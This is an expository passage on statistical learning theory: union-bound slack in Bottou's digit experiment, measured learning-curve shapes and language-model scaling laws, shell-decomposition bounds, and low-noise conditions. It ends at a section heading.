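For a fixed vector, the gap between training and test error depends only on how a random split divides the errors. Suppose a network misreads 108 of the 1,000 digits, which matches the average of the two median errors. If we randomly split the digits into two halves of 500, each half gets 54 errors on average, and the two error rates typically differ by about 2 percentage points. A difference of 6.5 points occurs in only about one split in a thousand. A gap that large was typical in the experiment because training adjusts the network to one half of the data, so the vector isn't fixed in advance.

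The union bound allows for this by multiplying the probability for one vector by the number of possible vectors. The standard approach counts every vector that some setting of the weights could produce. Bottou takes this to be all 2^1000, or about 10^301, because the network's VC dimension is larger than the number of images. The resulting bound on the median test error is 1.25, which is vacuous.

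The bound would match the observed error of 0.14 if there were only 62 vectors. It depends on the logarithm of that number, so even 10^8 vectors would raise it only to about 0.22.

Bottou therefore tried to count only the vectors that training actually produces. He trained the network on 18,000 random splits and got 18,000 different vectors. If there were only 10^8 equally likely vectors, the chance of a repeat would have been about 80 per cent, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem. The true number is therefore probably above 10^8, but the experiment gives no useful upper limit. There are about 10^299 ways to halve 1,000 images, and in principle each could lead to a different vector. The limit of 0.22 assumes a count of 10^8, so it isn't an established bound for this network.

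The distances between vectors were more informative. Two typical vectors differed on about 75 of the 1,000 images. When Bottou randomly shuffled the entries of each vector, which kept its number of errors but left only chance overlap, the typical distance rose to about 180. Two networks that each misread 100 digits and differ on 75 share more than 60 mistakes, compared with about ten if the mistakes were independent, so the union bound counts nearly the same event many times.

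Most of the variation came from a minority of the images. The network either classified each of the others correctly on every split or misclassified it on every split. The images it always misclassified may have been mislabelled.

Bottou grouped the vectors into balls to make use of the overlap. Each ball contains the vectors that differ from a central vector on at most c images. The bound then counts only the balls, but it must allow for an additional gap of c/500, because a vector's gap can differ by that much from the gap at the centre of its ball. A single ball of radius 120 covered all the vectors from 10,000 splits, but its allowance is 24 percentage points. Balls of radius 50 need an allowance of only 10 points, and it took 3,317 of them to cover the same vectors. With these balls, the limit on the median test error is about 0.28, twice the observed value. This limit uses a count that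 Bottou could carry out, unlike the limit of 0.22.

This experiment isolates the overlap better than it isolates any other source of slack, because shuffling the vectors changes only the overlap. It doesn't measure the slack from symmetrisation, because every split has a real test half. The urn calculation already includes the lower variance of rare errors, even in the vacuous bound.

Bottou's results do not separate the effects of the data from those of the learner. Digits are easier than the worst possible data, and training finds only some of the functions that the network could represent, so both limit the vectors that appear. Bottou does not report training the same network on randomly relabelled digits, which would have changed the data but not the learning procedure. Vorontsov (2009), in *Splitting and similarity phenomena in the sets of classifiers*, estimated two of the effects separately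 and found that low overfitting requires both similarity between classifiers and a set in which only a few classifiers have low error.

Bottou's case study covers one old network and 1,000 images, so its numbers don't carry over to today's much larger networks. It also bounds only the difference between two halves of the same dataset. *Rejoinder* (Bottou, 2014) explains that unnoticed conditions can affect a whole dataset. For example, if all the digits came from one post office, the two halves would resemble each other even if people elsewhere wrote differently.

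Estimating the test error directly also takes far less work than constructing such a bound, and Bottou agrees that held-out examples nearly always give a better estimate of the risk. He values bounds because theorists have to describe certain phenomena to construct them. His own bound can be accurate only if it accounts for the overlap between vectors, and he expects that other accurate bounds or efficient learning algorithms must account for it too.

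## How fast does error fall in experiments?

Measured learning curves show how fast the error falls as the sample grows, which Bottou's results can't do because he trained every network on 500 images. The rates vary widely. On some artificial tasks the error falls exponentially, and on very similar ones it falls at about the rate of the bound. For large neural networks trained on text, images or speech, the error is far below the bound but often falls more slowly than the textbook rate of 1/√n.

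### Four tasks for small networks

Cohn and Tesauro (1990) ran an early, careful test in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* They trained small neural networks on four tasks that the networks could solve perfectly, so the faster, realisable rate of d/n applies. In the majority task, the network receives 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 if more than half of them are 1. In the threshold task, the inputs are instead real numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 if they add up to more than 25. A linear classifier can solve both. The other two tasks each have 25 inputs that pose a majority or threshold problem, plus a binary input that reverses the correct answer when it is 1. These tasks require a hidden layer, and Cohn and Tesauro used one with three units.

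Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each sample size on the linear tasks and 40 on the reversing tasks. Sample sizes increased in steps of 20, from 40 to 500 examples for the linear tasks and from 40 to 1,000 for the reversing tasks. Each network got new training examples and new random initial weights, and they tested it on 2,048 fresh examples. They discarded runs in which the network failed to fit its training examples in the time allowed, between 4 and 13 per cent of the total depending on the task.

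If the error falls exponentially, its logarithm plotted against n is a straight line, and if it falls like 1/n, its reciprocal is. Cohn and Tesauro drew both plots for each task and calculated r², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line. They also added realistic noise to each fitted curve many times to see how good a fit to expect if that curve were the true one.

For binary majority, the exponential curve fitted the data with an r² of 0.982, which was better than its fit to 40 per cent of the datasets simulated from it. The 1/n curve was rejected because its fit to the data was better than its fit to only 6 per cent of its own simulated datasets. The result was reversed for real-valued inputs, where r² was 0.996 for the 1/n curve and 0.943 for the exponential.

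The reversing tasks followed the same pattern. Both curves changed shape at about 200 examples, so Cohn and Tesauro fitted only the part beyond that. The exponential fitted the binary version better (0.994 against 0.940), and 1/n fitted the real-valued version better (0.997 against 0.959). Cohn and Tesauro were less sure of the binary result this time, because the simulations did not rule out 1/n and part of the curve seemed to fall more slowly than an exponential.

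All four curves lay below both bounds that Cohn and Tesauro plotted. The distribution-free bound of Blumer and colleagues was so high for the networks with hidden units that it did not fit on the graph. The other was the d/n bound of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which is about 10 per cent for a linear classifier with 50 inputs and 500 examples. On the real-valued tasks, the measured errors were within a small constant factor of this bound. It may not strictly apply, because Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved it for a different learning method.

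Cohn and Tesauro concluded that worst-case bounds may reveal more about average performance than people had thought. The real-valued threshold task supports this because its error falls no faster than the worst case, even though its inputs cover their range evenly and nobody designed it to be hard. The two linear tasks have the same VC dimension, so the difference between them must come from the inputs. Physicists had suggested that exponential decay occurs when there is a gap between zero and the next smallest error a network can have. In a longer account, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), Cohn and Tesauro reported no evidence of such a gap in the tasks with exponential curves.

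### Hundreds of ordinary datasets

Most real datasets have noisy labels, so the error levels off above zero. A common formula for such a curve is a·n^(−b) + c, where c is the level the error approaches and b determines how fast.

Leaving out c can hide a fast rate completely. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give an exact result by Peterson for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x has label 1 with probability x. The expected error is

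1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

Between 10 and 100 examples, the error falls only from 34.4 to 33.3 per cent, so a power law fitted without the constant c would have an exponent of about 0.01. But the part of the error above its limit of one third shrinks by a factor of about 70, nearly as fast as 1/n². The irreducible error, which is that of the best possible rule for these data, is 25 per cent, so this learner's error will stay at least 8 points above it however much data it gets.

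Viering and Loog reviewed decades of attempts to fit formulas to measured curves and found none that suits every learner. The power law with an offset c often fits best, but there are clear exceptions. Brumen and colleagues studied decision trees on 121 datasets and found that 86 of the curves fitted at least one candidate formula well. An exponential with an offset fitted best for 64 of those curves, and the power law with an offset for only 13. However, the study judged each formula only on the points used to fit it, which is little evidence of how well it predicts the error on larger samples.

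Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *LCDB 1.0*, the Learning Curve Database, by training 20 standard classifiers on 246 datasets, with 25 random splits of each. They fitted 16 formulas to the early part of each curve and tested how well each formula predicted the error at the largest sample size. The exponential without an offset did worst, with an average rank of 14.9 out of 16, and the power law without one ranked 10.3. With an offset, the power law ranked 7.3 and the exponential 8.8, so the order that Brumen and colleagues found for decision trees doesn't hold for classifiers in general.

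Formulas with four parameters did better still. Mohr and colleagues put these two at the top:

c + b(a − c)/(b + n^k)  and  c − b·exp(−a·n^k)

The formula on the left starts near a and eventually approaches c like a power of n, while the one on the right eventually approaches c faster than any power of n. Both predicted the measured curves about equally well, so these datasets are too small, or the measurements too noisy, to show whether the error typically decays like a power of n.

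Many of the curves had also nearly stopped falling. When Mohr and colleagues fitted the formulas to samples of up to 80 per cent of the available data, the last measured value predicted the final error better than any of the formulas did.

More training data can even increase error. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), the newer version of the database, covers 32 learners and 265 datasets, with four times as many sample sizes per curve as the older version. A statistical test finds that about 15 per cent of its curves are irregular, meaning that the error rises significantly somewhere or that the gains from extra data fail to diminish steadily. The same test finds irregularities in only 8 per cent of the older, coarser curves. At most 5 per cent of curves should fail the test by chance.

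The irregular curves come mostly from a few learners. Single decision trees and the tree-based method CatBoost have them on 1.5 per cent of datasets, linear discriminant analysis on 38 per cent, and TabNet, a neural network for tables, on 74 per cent. For linear discriminant analysis, the error tends to peak when the number of examples is close to the number of features. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so tuning might remove some of the irregularities. Standardising the inputs removed most of them for one type of neural network. A distribution-free bound falls steadily with n, but it only limits the error from above, so the irregular curves don't contradict it.

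### Large networks and small exponents

The pattern in deep learning is different. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found power-law learning curves in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For German-to-English translation the exponent was about 0.128, whereas the theory the paper cites predicts 0.5 for a model of fixed size. At the measured exponent, halving the error takes about 225 times as much data, instead of four times.

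The exponents in the experiments by Hestness and colleagues ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, according to Viering and Loog. They depended mostly on the domain, while network architecture mainly moved the whole curve up or down. Viering and Loog point out that Hestness and colleagues tried no competing formulas and reported no measure of fit. They also cite work that included an offset when modelling error rates and found larger exponents, of 0.3 and 0.7.

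For language models, developers now usually separate the effect of data from the effect of model size. Their loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, a token being a word or part of one. The unit is the nat. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 study and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/n^β

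Here N is the number of parameters, n is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train. The data exponent β was 0.28 in their paper.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got a β of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, and an E of 1.82 instead of 1.69. One of the original paper's authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit even worse.

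Hoffmann and colleagues also published a confidence interval only about 0.001 wide for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with computing power. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent reconstruction of 115 of their results, which gave an interval more than forty times as wide.

The exponents also depend on the training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists published estimates from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the ratio of β to α ranges from 0.82 to 1.37 across three datasets. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a β of 0.874, above one half, for models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of computer-generated textbooks and stories. But many measured exponents are below one half, including both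 estimates from the Chinchilla data and the whole range from 2017.

### How error can fall slowly and still be far below the bound

A small exponent may look like a violation of the theory, since distribution-free bounds on the excess risk fall like 1/√n. But those bounds compare a learned model with the best one in a fixed class, and most of a language model's loss has nothing to do with that comparison. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion in all. With the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted loss for a model of this kind is 1.97 nats per token, which divides as follows:

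| Part of the loss | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Irreducible error, because text is partly unpredictable | 1.817 |
| Limited model size, a form of approximation error | 0.082 |
| Limited data | 0.075 |

More data reduces only the last part of the loss. Doubling the data would shrink that part by 22 per cent but lower the total loss by less than 1 per cent.

To compare the last part with the simple bound for finite classes, we assume that tokens are independent and that training finds the model with the lowest training loss, though neither is quite true. If each parameter takes 16 bits and the loss is at most 10.8 nats (the loss from giving 50,000 tokens equal probability), the bound on the excess over the best model of the same size is 11.4 nats. This is vacuous because it exceeds the maximum loss, and it is about 150 times the 0.075 nats in the table.

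For a model of fixed size, the bound falls like n^(−0.5) and the measured shortfall like n^(−0.37), so the two get closer as the data grow. At these rates they would meet only after the data had grown by a factor of about 10^16. If the bound applies, the measured power law has to steepen before then, but no experiment will come close to using that much data.

In practice, developers enlarge the model along with the data. If they use 20 tokens per parameter, the logarithm of the class size grows in proportion to n, so the simple bound is 11.4 nats at every scale. The measured loss still falls, so the bound matches neither the trend nor the level of the loss.

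*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gap between test and training loss tends to be extremely small for language models that see their training data only once or a few times. Such a model's training loss is high for nearly the same reasons as its test loss, namely that text is unpredictable and the model hasn't yet learned everything it could. A scaling exponent therefore describes how fast the model learns, but gives little information about how fast the gap closes. The paper's bound, which uses the observed losses and a compressed version of the model, limits the gap to about 1.8 nats in a typical example. That is far better than 11.4, but still nearly as large as the training loss of about 2.

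When the model grows with the data, as it did in the 2017 experiments, the measured curve also includes a falling approximation error. How fast this error falls depends on how hard the true pattern is to represent, and no distribution-free theorem limits the rate.

Rare situations can slow learning further. The error from any one rare input eventually falls exponentially, as in the earlier table, but text contains words and facts of widely varying rarity, and a sum of many exponentials with different rates can produce a power law. For example, suppose the i-th most common situation has a probability proportional to i^(−1.5), and a learner handles every situation correctly once it has seen it. The chance that the next situation is new then falls roughly like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) lists this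 as one of three mechanisms that produce power laws of the same shape, so we can't identify the mechanism from the shape of a curve.

### Telling one curve from another

An exponential and a power law are hard to tell apart over a short range. Suppose the error is 10 per cent at 200 training examples and 5 per cent at 400. At 300, it would be 6.7 per cent if it falls like 1/n and 7.1 per cent if it falls exponentially. This difference is smaller than the standard error of a single network's measured error on 2,048 test examples, which is about 0.6 percentage points. At 4,000 training examples, however, the error would be 0.5 per cent on the 1/n curve and one mistake in five million on the exponential.

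A high r² doesn't establish that a fitted curve has the right form. In Cohn and Tesauro's experiments, the form they judged less suitable still had an r² of at least 0.94 on each of the three tasks for which both values are legible. They had stronger evidence than r² alone, because they averaged many networks and compared each fit with simulated data, but they still could not rule out 1/n for one of the binary tasks.

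The same difficulty affects much larger experiments. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with an alternative that combines the effects of model size and data differently. On one collection of training runs, their r² values are 0.995 and 0.998, but the alternative has less than half the error when extrapolated to larger datasets.

Even with the formula fixed, the data may not determine its parameters. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for parameter values that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the values from the standard fitting method. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing in each set. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

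Exponents are hard to estimate partly because a lower offset can compensate for a smaller exponent. For a model like Chinchilla, the original coefficients and those of Besiroglu and colleagues predict total losses within 3 per cent of each other, but the original ones attribute nearly twice as much of the loss to limited data. The fit also can't separate the effects of model size and data if the experiments always increase both in the same proportion. In its Wikipedia experiments, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* estimated the coefficient A at about 4.3 million when the proportion was fixed and 239 when it varied.

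Viering and Loog recommend trying several formulas and testing them on sample sizes left out of the fit. The exponents below therefore describe the range of sample sizes that each experiment covered. A larger exponent means that error falls faster. The bounds in the last column have an exponent of 1 in the realisable case and 0.5 in the agnostic case.

| Task | Source | Form of decay | Exponent | Comparison with the bound |
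|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 50 binary inputs | Cohn and Tesauro | Exponential | None; faster than any power | Falls faster than the realisable bound |
| Threshold on 50 real inputs | Cohn and Tesauro | 1/n | 1 | Same rate, within a small constant factor |
| Majority with a reversing input | Cohn and Tesauro | Probably exponential | None if exponential | Appears to fall faster than the realisable bound |
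| Threshold with a reversing input | Cohn and Tesauro | 1/n | 1 | Same rate, within a small constant factor |
| 246 ordinary classification datasets | Mohr and colleagues | Levels off; power and stretched exponential fit about equally well | Varies | No bound calculated |
| German-to-English translation | Hestness and colleagues | Power law | 0.128 | Falls more slowly than the agnostic bound |
| Language models, Chinchilla data | Besiroglu and colleagues | Power law with an offset | 0.37 for the data term | Falls more slowly, but about 150 times below the simple bound at Chinchilla's size |
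| Language models, Cosmopedia | *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* | Power law with an offset | 0.87 for the data term | Falls faster than the agnostic bound |

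## How much sharper is a bound that knows the input distribution?

Ignoring logarithmic factors, distribution-free bounds give a learning curve one of two shapes, d/n or √(d/n). Measured curves are more varied. A bound derived for a known input distribution can take other shapes. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues derived such bounds in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1996). In one of their examples, the sample size needed for perfect learning falls from about 1,000 to about 10.

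### Sorting hypotheses by their risk

The standard argument for the realisable case shows that the probability that at least one hypothesis with risk above ε fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. It treats every such hypothesis as if its risk were exactly ε, so it greatly overestimates the chance that the worst ones fit. With ε at 1 per cent and 1,000 examples, it assigns a hypothesis that is wrong half the time a 4 in 100,000 chance of fitting them all, when the true probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

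Haussler and colleagues instead group hypotheses with the same risk into error shells. If a shell contains Q hypotheses of risk ε, an average of Q(1 − ε)^n of them fit all n examples in the sample. By the union bound, the probability that any hypothesis with risk above a chosen threshold fits the sample is at most the sum of these averages over the shells above that threshold. If the sum is below δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every learner that fits the sample has a risk no higher than the threshold.

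Suppose a class has one perfect hypothesis, ten with a risk of 5 per cent and a million with a risk of 50 per cent. With δ = 0.05, the standard argument needs 328 examples to rule out everything except the perfect hypothesis, while the sum over shells needs only 104. After 104 examples, the expected number of the million bad hypotheses that still fit the data is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶, so almost all the remaining chance of failure comes from the ten with a risk of 5 per cent.

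In large classes, the biggest shells are usually the ones with high risk, whose members also fail soonest. A shell still matters if its size outweighs its members' small chance of survival:

ln Q(ε) > −n·ln(1 − ε)

We can plot both sides against ε. The left side doesn't depend on the sample size n. The right side starts at zero and rises with ε, more steeply for larger n. The rightmost crossing of the two curves bounds the risk, because the sample has almost certainly eliminated every hypothesis in the shells beyond it. As n grows, this crossing moves left and traces out the learning curve. Physicists call the left side entropy and the right side energy.

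To make the argument exact, Haussler and colleagues let the number of parameters, N, and the number of examples go to infinity in a fixed proportion. The average number of survivors in a shell then becomes either enormous or negligible, so δ no longer matters.

The shape of the size curve determines how the error falls. If the curve is flat, the crossing point moves smoothly left and the limit falls roughly like 1/n. If the curve has a hump, the crossing point jumps left if the rising line clears the top of the hump. Several humps can produce several drops, but a small hump has no effect if the line is already above it when it clears a larger one.

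### Perceptrons with weights of +1 or −1

A perceptron here is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. Haussler and colleagues restrict each of its N weights to +1 or −1, which leaves 2^N perceptrons, and assume that the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Two perceptrons then disagree with a probability proportional to the angle between their weight vectors. One that differs from the target in j weights has a risk of

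(1/π)·arccos(1 − 2j/N)

The number of perceptrons in this shell is the number of ways to choose j weights out of N. With 1,000 weights, one wrong weight gives a risk of 2 per cent, 146 wrong weights give 25 per cent, and 500 give 50 per cent. The shell sizes and risks are the same whichever weight vector is the target.

The size curve is a single hump, and the crossing points give these limits for large N:

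| Examples per weight | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 32% |
| 1.448 | 25% |
| Above 1.448 | 0 |

For N = 1,000, the sum over shells shows how abrupt the drop is. After 1,400 examples, an average of about two million wrong perceptrons still fit the sample, most of them with a risk near 26 per cent. After 1,500 examples the average is below one-millionth, because the extra hundred examples multiply each one's chance of still fitting by about 10⁻¹³. The risk falls from 25 per cent to zero without a slow decline because too few perceptrons have low risk. Only 1,000 have a single wrong weight, and with a risk of 2 per cent each, they are nearly certain to have misclassified an example long before this point.

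With n examples, the standard bound for a finite class is roughly 0.69N/n here. It guarantees perfect learning only once it falls below the smallest possible non-zero risk, about 0.64/√N. Reaching that point requires on the order of N^(3/2) examples, or about 34,000 for N = 1,000.

The true error could fall gradually even where an upper bound on it drops suddenly. Physicists had calculated the true curve with the replica method, which exchanges two limits without proof that this is valid. For a learner that picks at random among the perceptrons that fit the sample, the method gives a drop to zero error at 1.245 examples per weight. The rigorous upper bound on that number, 1.448, is about 16 per cent higher.

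Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the replica formulas are correct for a broad family of generalized linear models, and put the drop at about 1.249. They assume independent input coordinates and randomly chosen true weights, and take the limit of large N. Their result applies both to the best possible learner and to one that randomly picks a perceptron that fits the data.

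If the large-N limit is a good approximation at N = 1,000, most samples of 1,400 examples rule out every wrong perceptron. The average of two million remaining wrong perceptrons must then come from rare samples that leave far more than that. Similar perceptrons tend to fit the same samples. The union bound doesn't account for this, just as it didn't for the networks in Bottou's experiment.

These results also don't guarantee that a practical algorithm can find a perceptron that fits. The message-passing algorithm studied by Barbier and colleagues reaches perfect generalisation only above about 1.493 examples per weight. They left open whether any efficient algorithm can succeed between 1.249 and 1.493.

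A small amount of unavoidable error also removes the drop. Haussler and colleagues removed the target and the perceptrons closest to it from the class, so that even the best remaining hypothesis made some errors. When its risk was 0.5 per cent, their limit still dropped suddenly, at about 2.06 examples per weight. Once the best risk exceeded about 1.2 per cent, the limit fell smoothly. When they instead added random noise to the inputs, the drop disappeared at a best risk of about 2 per cent. Most real problems have an irreducible error above these levels, which may be one reason sharp drops are rare in ordinary learning curves.

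### When the target matters as well

A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all the variables on its list are 1. Suppose there are N binary variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target always outputs 1. A conjunction of i variables is then wrong with probability 1 − 2^(−i), so every conjunction of one or more variables has a risk of at least one half.

Each example rules out every conjunction that contains a variable whose value is 0 in that example. This removes about half the remaining variables each time, so it takes about log₂N examples to eliminate them all. With N = 1,024, the chance that only the target is left is 37 per cent after 10 examples and 97 per cent after 15. The sum over shells gives nearly the same answer, bounding the chance that any wrong conjunction survives 15 examples at 3 per cent. The standard argument counts all 2^1024 conjunctions as if each had a risk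 of one half, and needs 1,029 examples for 95 per cent confidence.

Now suppose the target always outputs 0, while the inputs and the class stay the same (the class also includes the always-0 function). A conjunction of i variables is now wrong with probability 2^(−i). Long conjunctions are almost always right, and there are a great many of them, so examples eliminate them slowly. With N = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, the sum over shells gives these limits:

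| Examples | Limit when the target is always 1 | Limit when the target is always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 25% |
| 100 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.4% |

The right-hand column falls roughly like (ln α)/α, where α is the number of examples divided by log₂N. Haussler and colleagues get a sudden drop for one target and a slow power law for the other, so knowing the input distribution is not enough to predict the learning curve, even for the same class.

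The slow curve also assumes that the learner picks the worst conjunction that fits the examples. When the target is always 0, a learner that always returns the longest fitting conjunction keeps all 1,024 variables and is wrong with probability only 2^(−1024). When the target is always 1, the same learner returns the worst conjunction that fits, but even then it makes no errors after about 15 examples.

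### Counting labellings under the real distribution

VC entropy is a milder way to use the input distribution. The growth function is the largest number of labellings possible on any n inputs, whereas VC entropy is the average logarithm of the number possible on n inputs drawn from the actual distribution. That number can be much smaller than the growth function, as in the earlier example of 100 features that were all weighted sums of five quantities.

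However, VC entropy doesn't account for how many errors each labelling contains. Haussler and colleagues therefore say that it changes the constants in the VC bounds but not the power laws, so it can't explain a sudden drop. It hardly helps with the ±1 perceptrons. Beyond about 1.25 examples per weight, nearly every perceptron labels the sample differently from the others, so the VC entropy is about 0.69N, the same as the logarithm of the class size. The improvement from about 34,000 examples to about 1,450 comes entirely from sorting the perceptrons by risk.

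### What the extra sharpness costs

We can't work out the size of each shell without knowing the input distribution and usually the target, which is what the learner is trying to find. Haussler and colleagues therefore call their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It explains how learning curves can take certain shapes, but an engineer with a new dataset normally can't calculate the bound.

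The shell sizes also don't determine the true curve. For almost any set of shell sizes, Haussler and colleagues construct a problem in which some hypothesis that fits the sample has about as high a risk as their theory allows. A sharper limit for the ±1 perceptrons therefore has to use something besides the shell sizes, such as the tendency of similar perceptrons to fit the same samples.

The method also requires a finite class, because in an infinite one the sum over shells can be infinite. *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism* (Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues) avoids this problem by counting error patterns on a finite sample and grouping them by number of errors. Its theorem includes both a VC bound and the sum over shells as special cases. The paper tests the theorem on straight lines through the origin of a plane, with inputs equally likely in every direction.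 The worst line that fits n examples has an expected risk of exactly 1.5/(n + 1), and the paper's bound lies between this curve and the VC bound. In this example the sharper analysis improves the constant, but the true curve is still a 1/n power law.

Langford and McAllester (2004), in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, removed the need to know the distribution, so their bound holds for every distribution, but they still assumed a finite class. They estimate the size of each shell by counting the hypotheses whose training error is close to that shell's risk. Because training errors scatter around the true risks, this count includes hypotheses from other shells, which loosens the bound. If the class grows quickly enough with the sample, this mixing persists however large the sample becomes.

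### Calculating the curve itself

For some learners, theorists can now calculate the error instead of only bounding it. Much of this work concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed non-linear features of the input and penalises large weights. Its error is the average squared difference between prediction and target.

The input distribution determines how strongly each feature varies. We can choose uncorrelated features and call their strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If there are more features than examples and the penalty is zero, the sample size fixes a threshold ν through the equation

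λ₁/(λ₁ + ν) + λ₂/(λ₂ + ν) + … = n

Each term is close to 1 for a feature much stronger than ν and close to 0 for a much weaker one. The sum is therefore roughly the number of features that n examples are enough to learn. More examples lower the threshold ν. Apart from a factor common to all features, the unlearned share of feature i's contribution to the squared error is (ν/(λᵢ + ν))². Label noise adds a separate term.

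*Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) proves that formulas of this kind become exact for one family of problems as the sample grows. In this family, the inputs are Gaussian with N coordinates, and the variance along the j-th main direction is proportional to j^(−a). The features are polynomials up to some fixed degree, the target is a polynomial they can represent, and the label noise is independent with mean zero. N and the sample size n grow together, with n proportional to a power of N.

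If a = 0, all directions vary equally and the error falls in steps. There are about N²/2 quadratic features of similar strength, so the learner can't learn the quadratic part of the target until n is of order N². The cubic part requires on the order of N³ examples. Sudden drops can therefore occur in infinite classes too, at least with squared error.

When the variances are unequal, the drops in error can come after fewer examples. If a is between 0 and 1 and the target depends mainly on the directions with the most variance, the part of degree k becomes learnable at about N^(k(1−a)) examples. With 1,000 coordinates and a = 0.25, the sample size for the quadratic part falls from about a million to about 32,000, ignoring constants. When a exceeds 1, the error from not yet having learned the target may fall abruptly or as a power law, depending on the target. Rizzi and colleagues obtain both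 kinds of curve from the same learning method by changing the data.

Real inputs aren't Gaussian, but Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found that treating them as Gaussian often works for images. They predicted learning curves on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet using only the covariance of the inputs and an estimate of how the target breaks down into polynomials. The predictions matched the measured curves well.

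This is far less information than the full input distribution, but estimating the polynomials still takes labelled data. The predictions also aren't guaranteed, because Karkada and colleagues proved their approximation only for Gaussian inputs and in limiting cases. The approximation was less accurate on simpler datasets whose coordinates look less Gaussian, including tabular data and MNIST's handwritten digits.

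## How does low label noise speed up learning?

The agnostic rate of √(d/n) is slow because of inputs whose labels are almost a coin toss. In the construction with biased coins, every input was like this. If a data source has few such inputs, the excess risk can fall faster than 1/√n even with noisy labels.

Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The best possible rule predicts 1 wherever η(x) is above one half and 0 elsewhere. Predicting the other label at x raises the error rate there by |2η(x) − 1|, which is 0.02 if η(x) is 0.51 and 0.8 if it is 0.9. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced the low-noise condition in 1999. In the form that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) use in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, it requires constants C and α such that, for a random input X and every t above zero,

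P( 0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t ) ≤ C·t^α

A larger α means fewer inputs with η close to one half, and α = 0 imposes no restriction. Inputs with η exactly one half don't count, because both predictions are equally good there.

The exponent α depends on how η crosses one half. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, as in Peterson's nearest-neighbour example. The share of inputs with η within t of one half is then 2t, so α = 1. *Local nearest neighbour classification with applications to semi-supervised learning* (2017) proves that α = 1 for a broad family of distributions in which η crosses one half at a non-zero slope. If η flattens at the crossing like a cubic, α is only 1/3.

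In the limiting case, written α = ∞, η always stays at least h/2 away from one half, for some fixed h above zero. Every label then agrees with the best rule with a probability of at least ½ + h/2. Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec studied this case, which is now often called Massart noise. The name "low noise" can be misleading here, because α is infinite even if 40 per cent of the labels are wrong at every input, when no rule can have an error below 40 per cent.

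### Mistakes are likely only where they are cheap

The biased coins show how the condition helps. A coin with bias b lands on its favoured side with probability ½ + b/2, so predicting the other side raises the error rate on that coin by b. After m tosses, the majority is often wrong only if the bias is below about 1/√m, so each likely mistake raises the error rate by at most about 1/√m. In the distribution-free worst case, every coin has a bias of about this size. If the biases are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes α = 1, only about one coin in √m is that close to fair. Because likely mistakes are then limited to a small share of coins and each adds little error, the expected excess risk is about 0.25/m.

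The table gives the expected excess risk of majority voting, in percentage points.

| Biases of the coins | 100 tosses per coin | 1,000 tosses per coin |
|---|---|---|
| All at the worst value for the sample size | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| All equal to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.000000002 |

These coins all come up equally often, but the condition also allows near-fair inputs to be rare, which makes them harder to learn. Suppose 90 per cent of the inputs have noiseless labels and ten coins with a bias of 0.1 share the other 10 per cent. This source satisfies the condition with the same α and C as the evenly spread biases. But out of 10,000 examples, each of these coins gets only about 100 tosses instead of 1,000, and the expected excess risk is 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.025. If we choose the hardest source of this kind at each sample size, the excess risk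 falls like n^(−2/3) rather than 1/n.

### The rate for empirical risk minimisation

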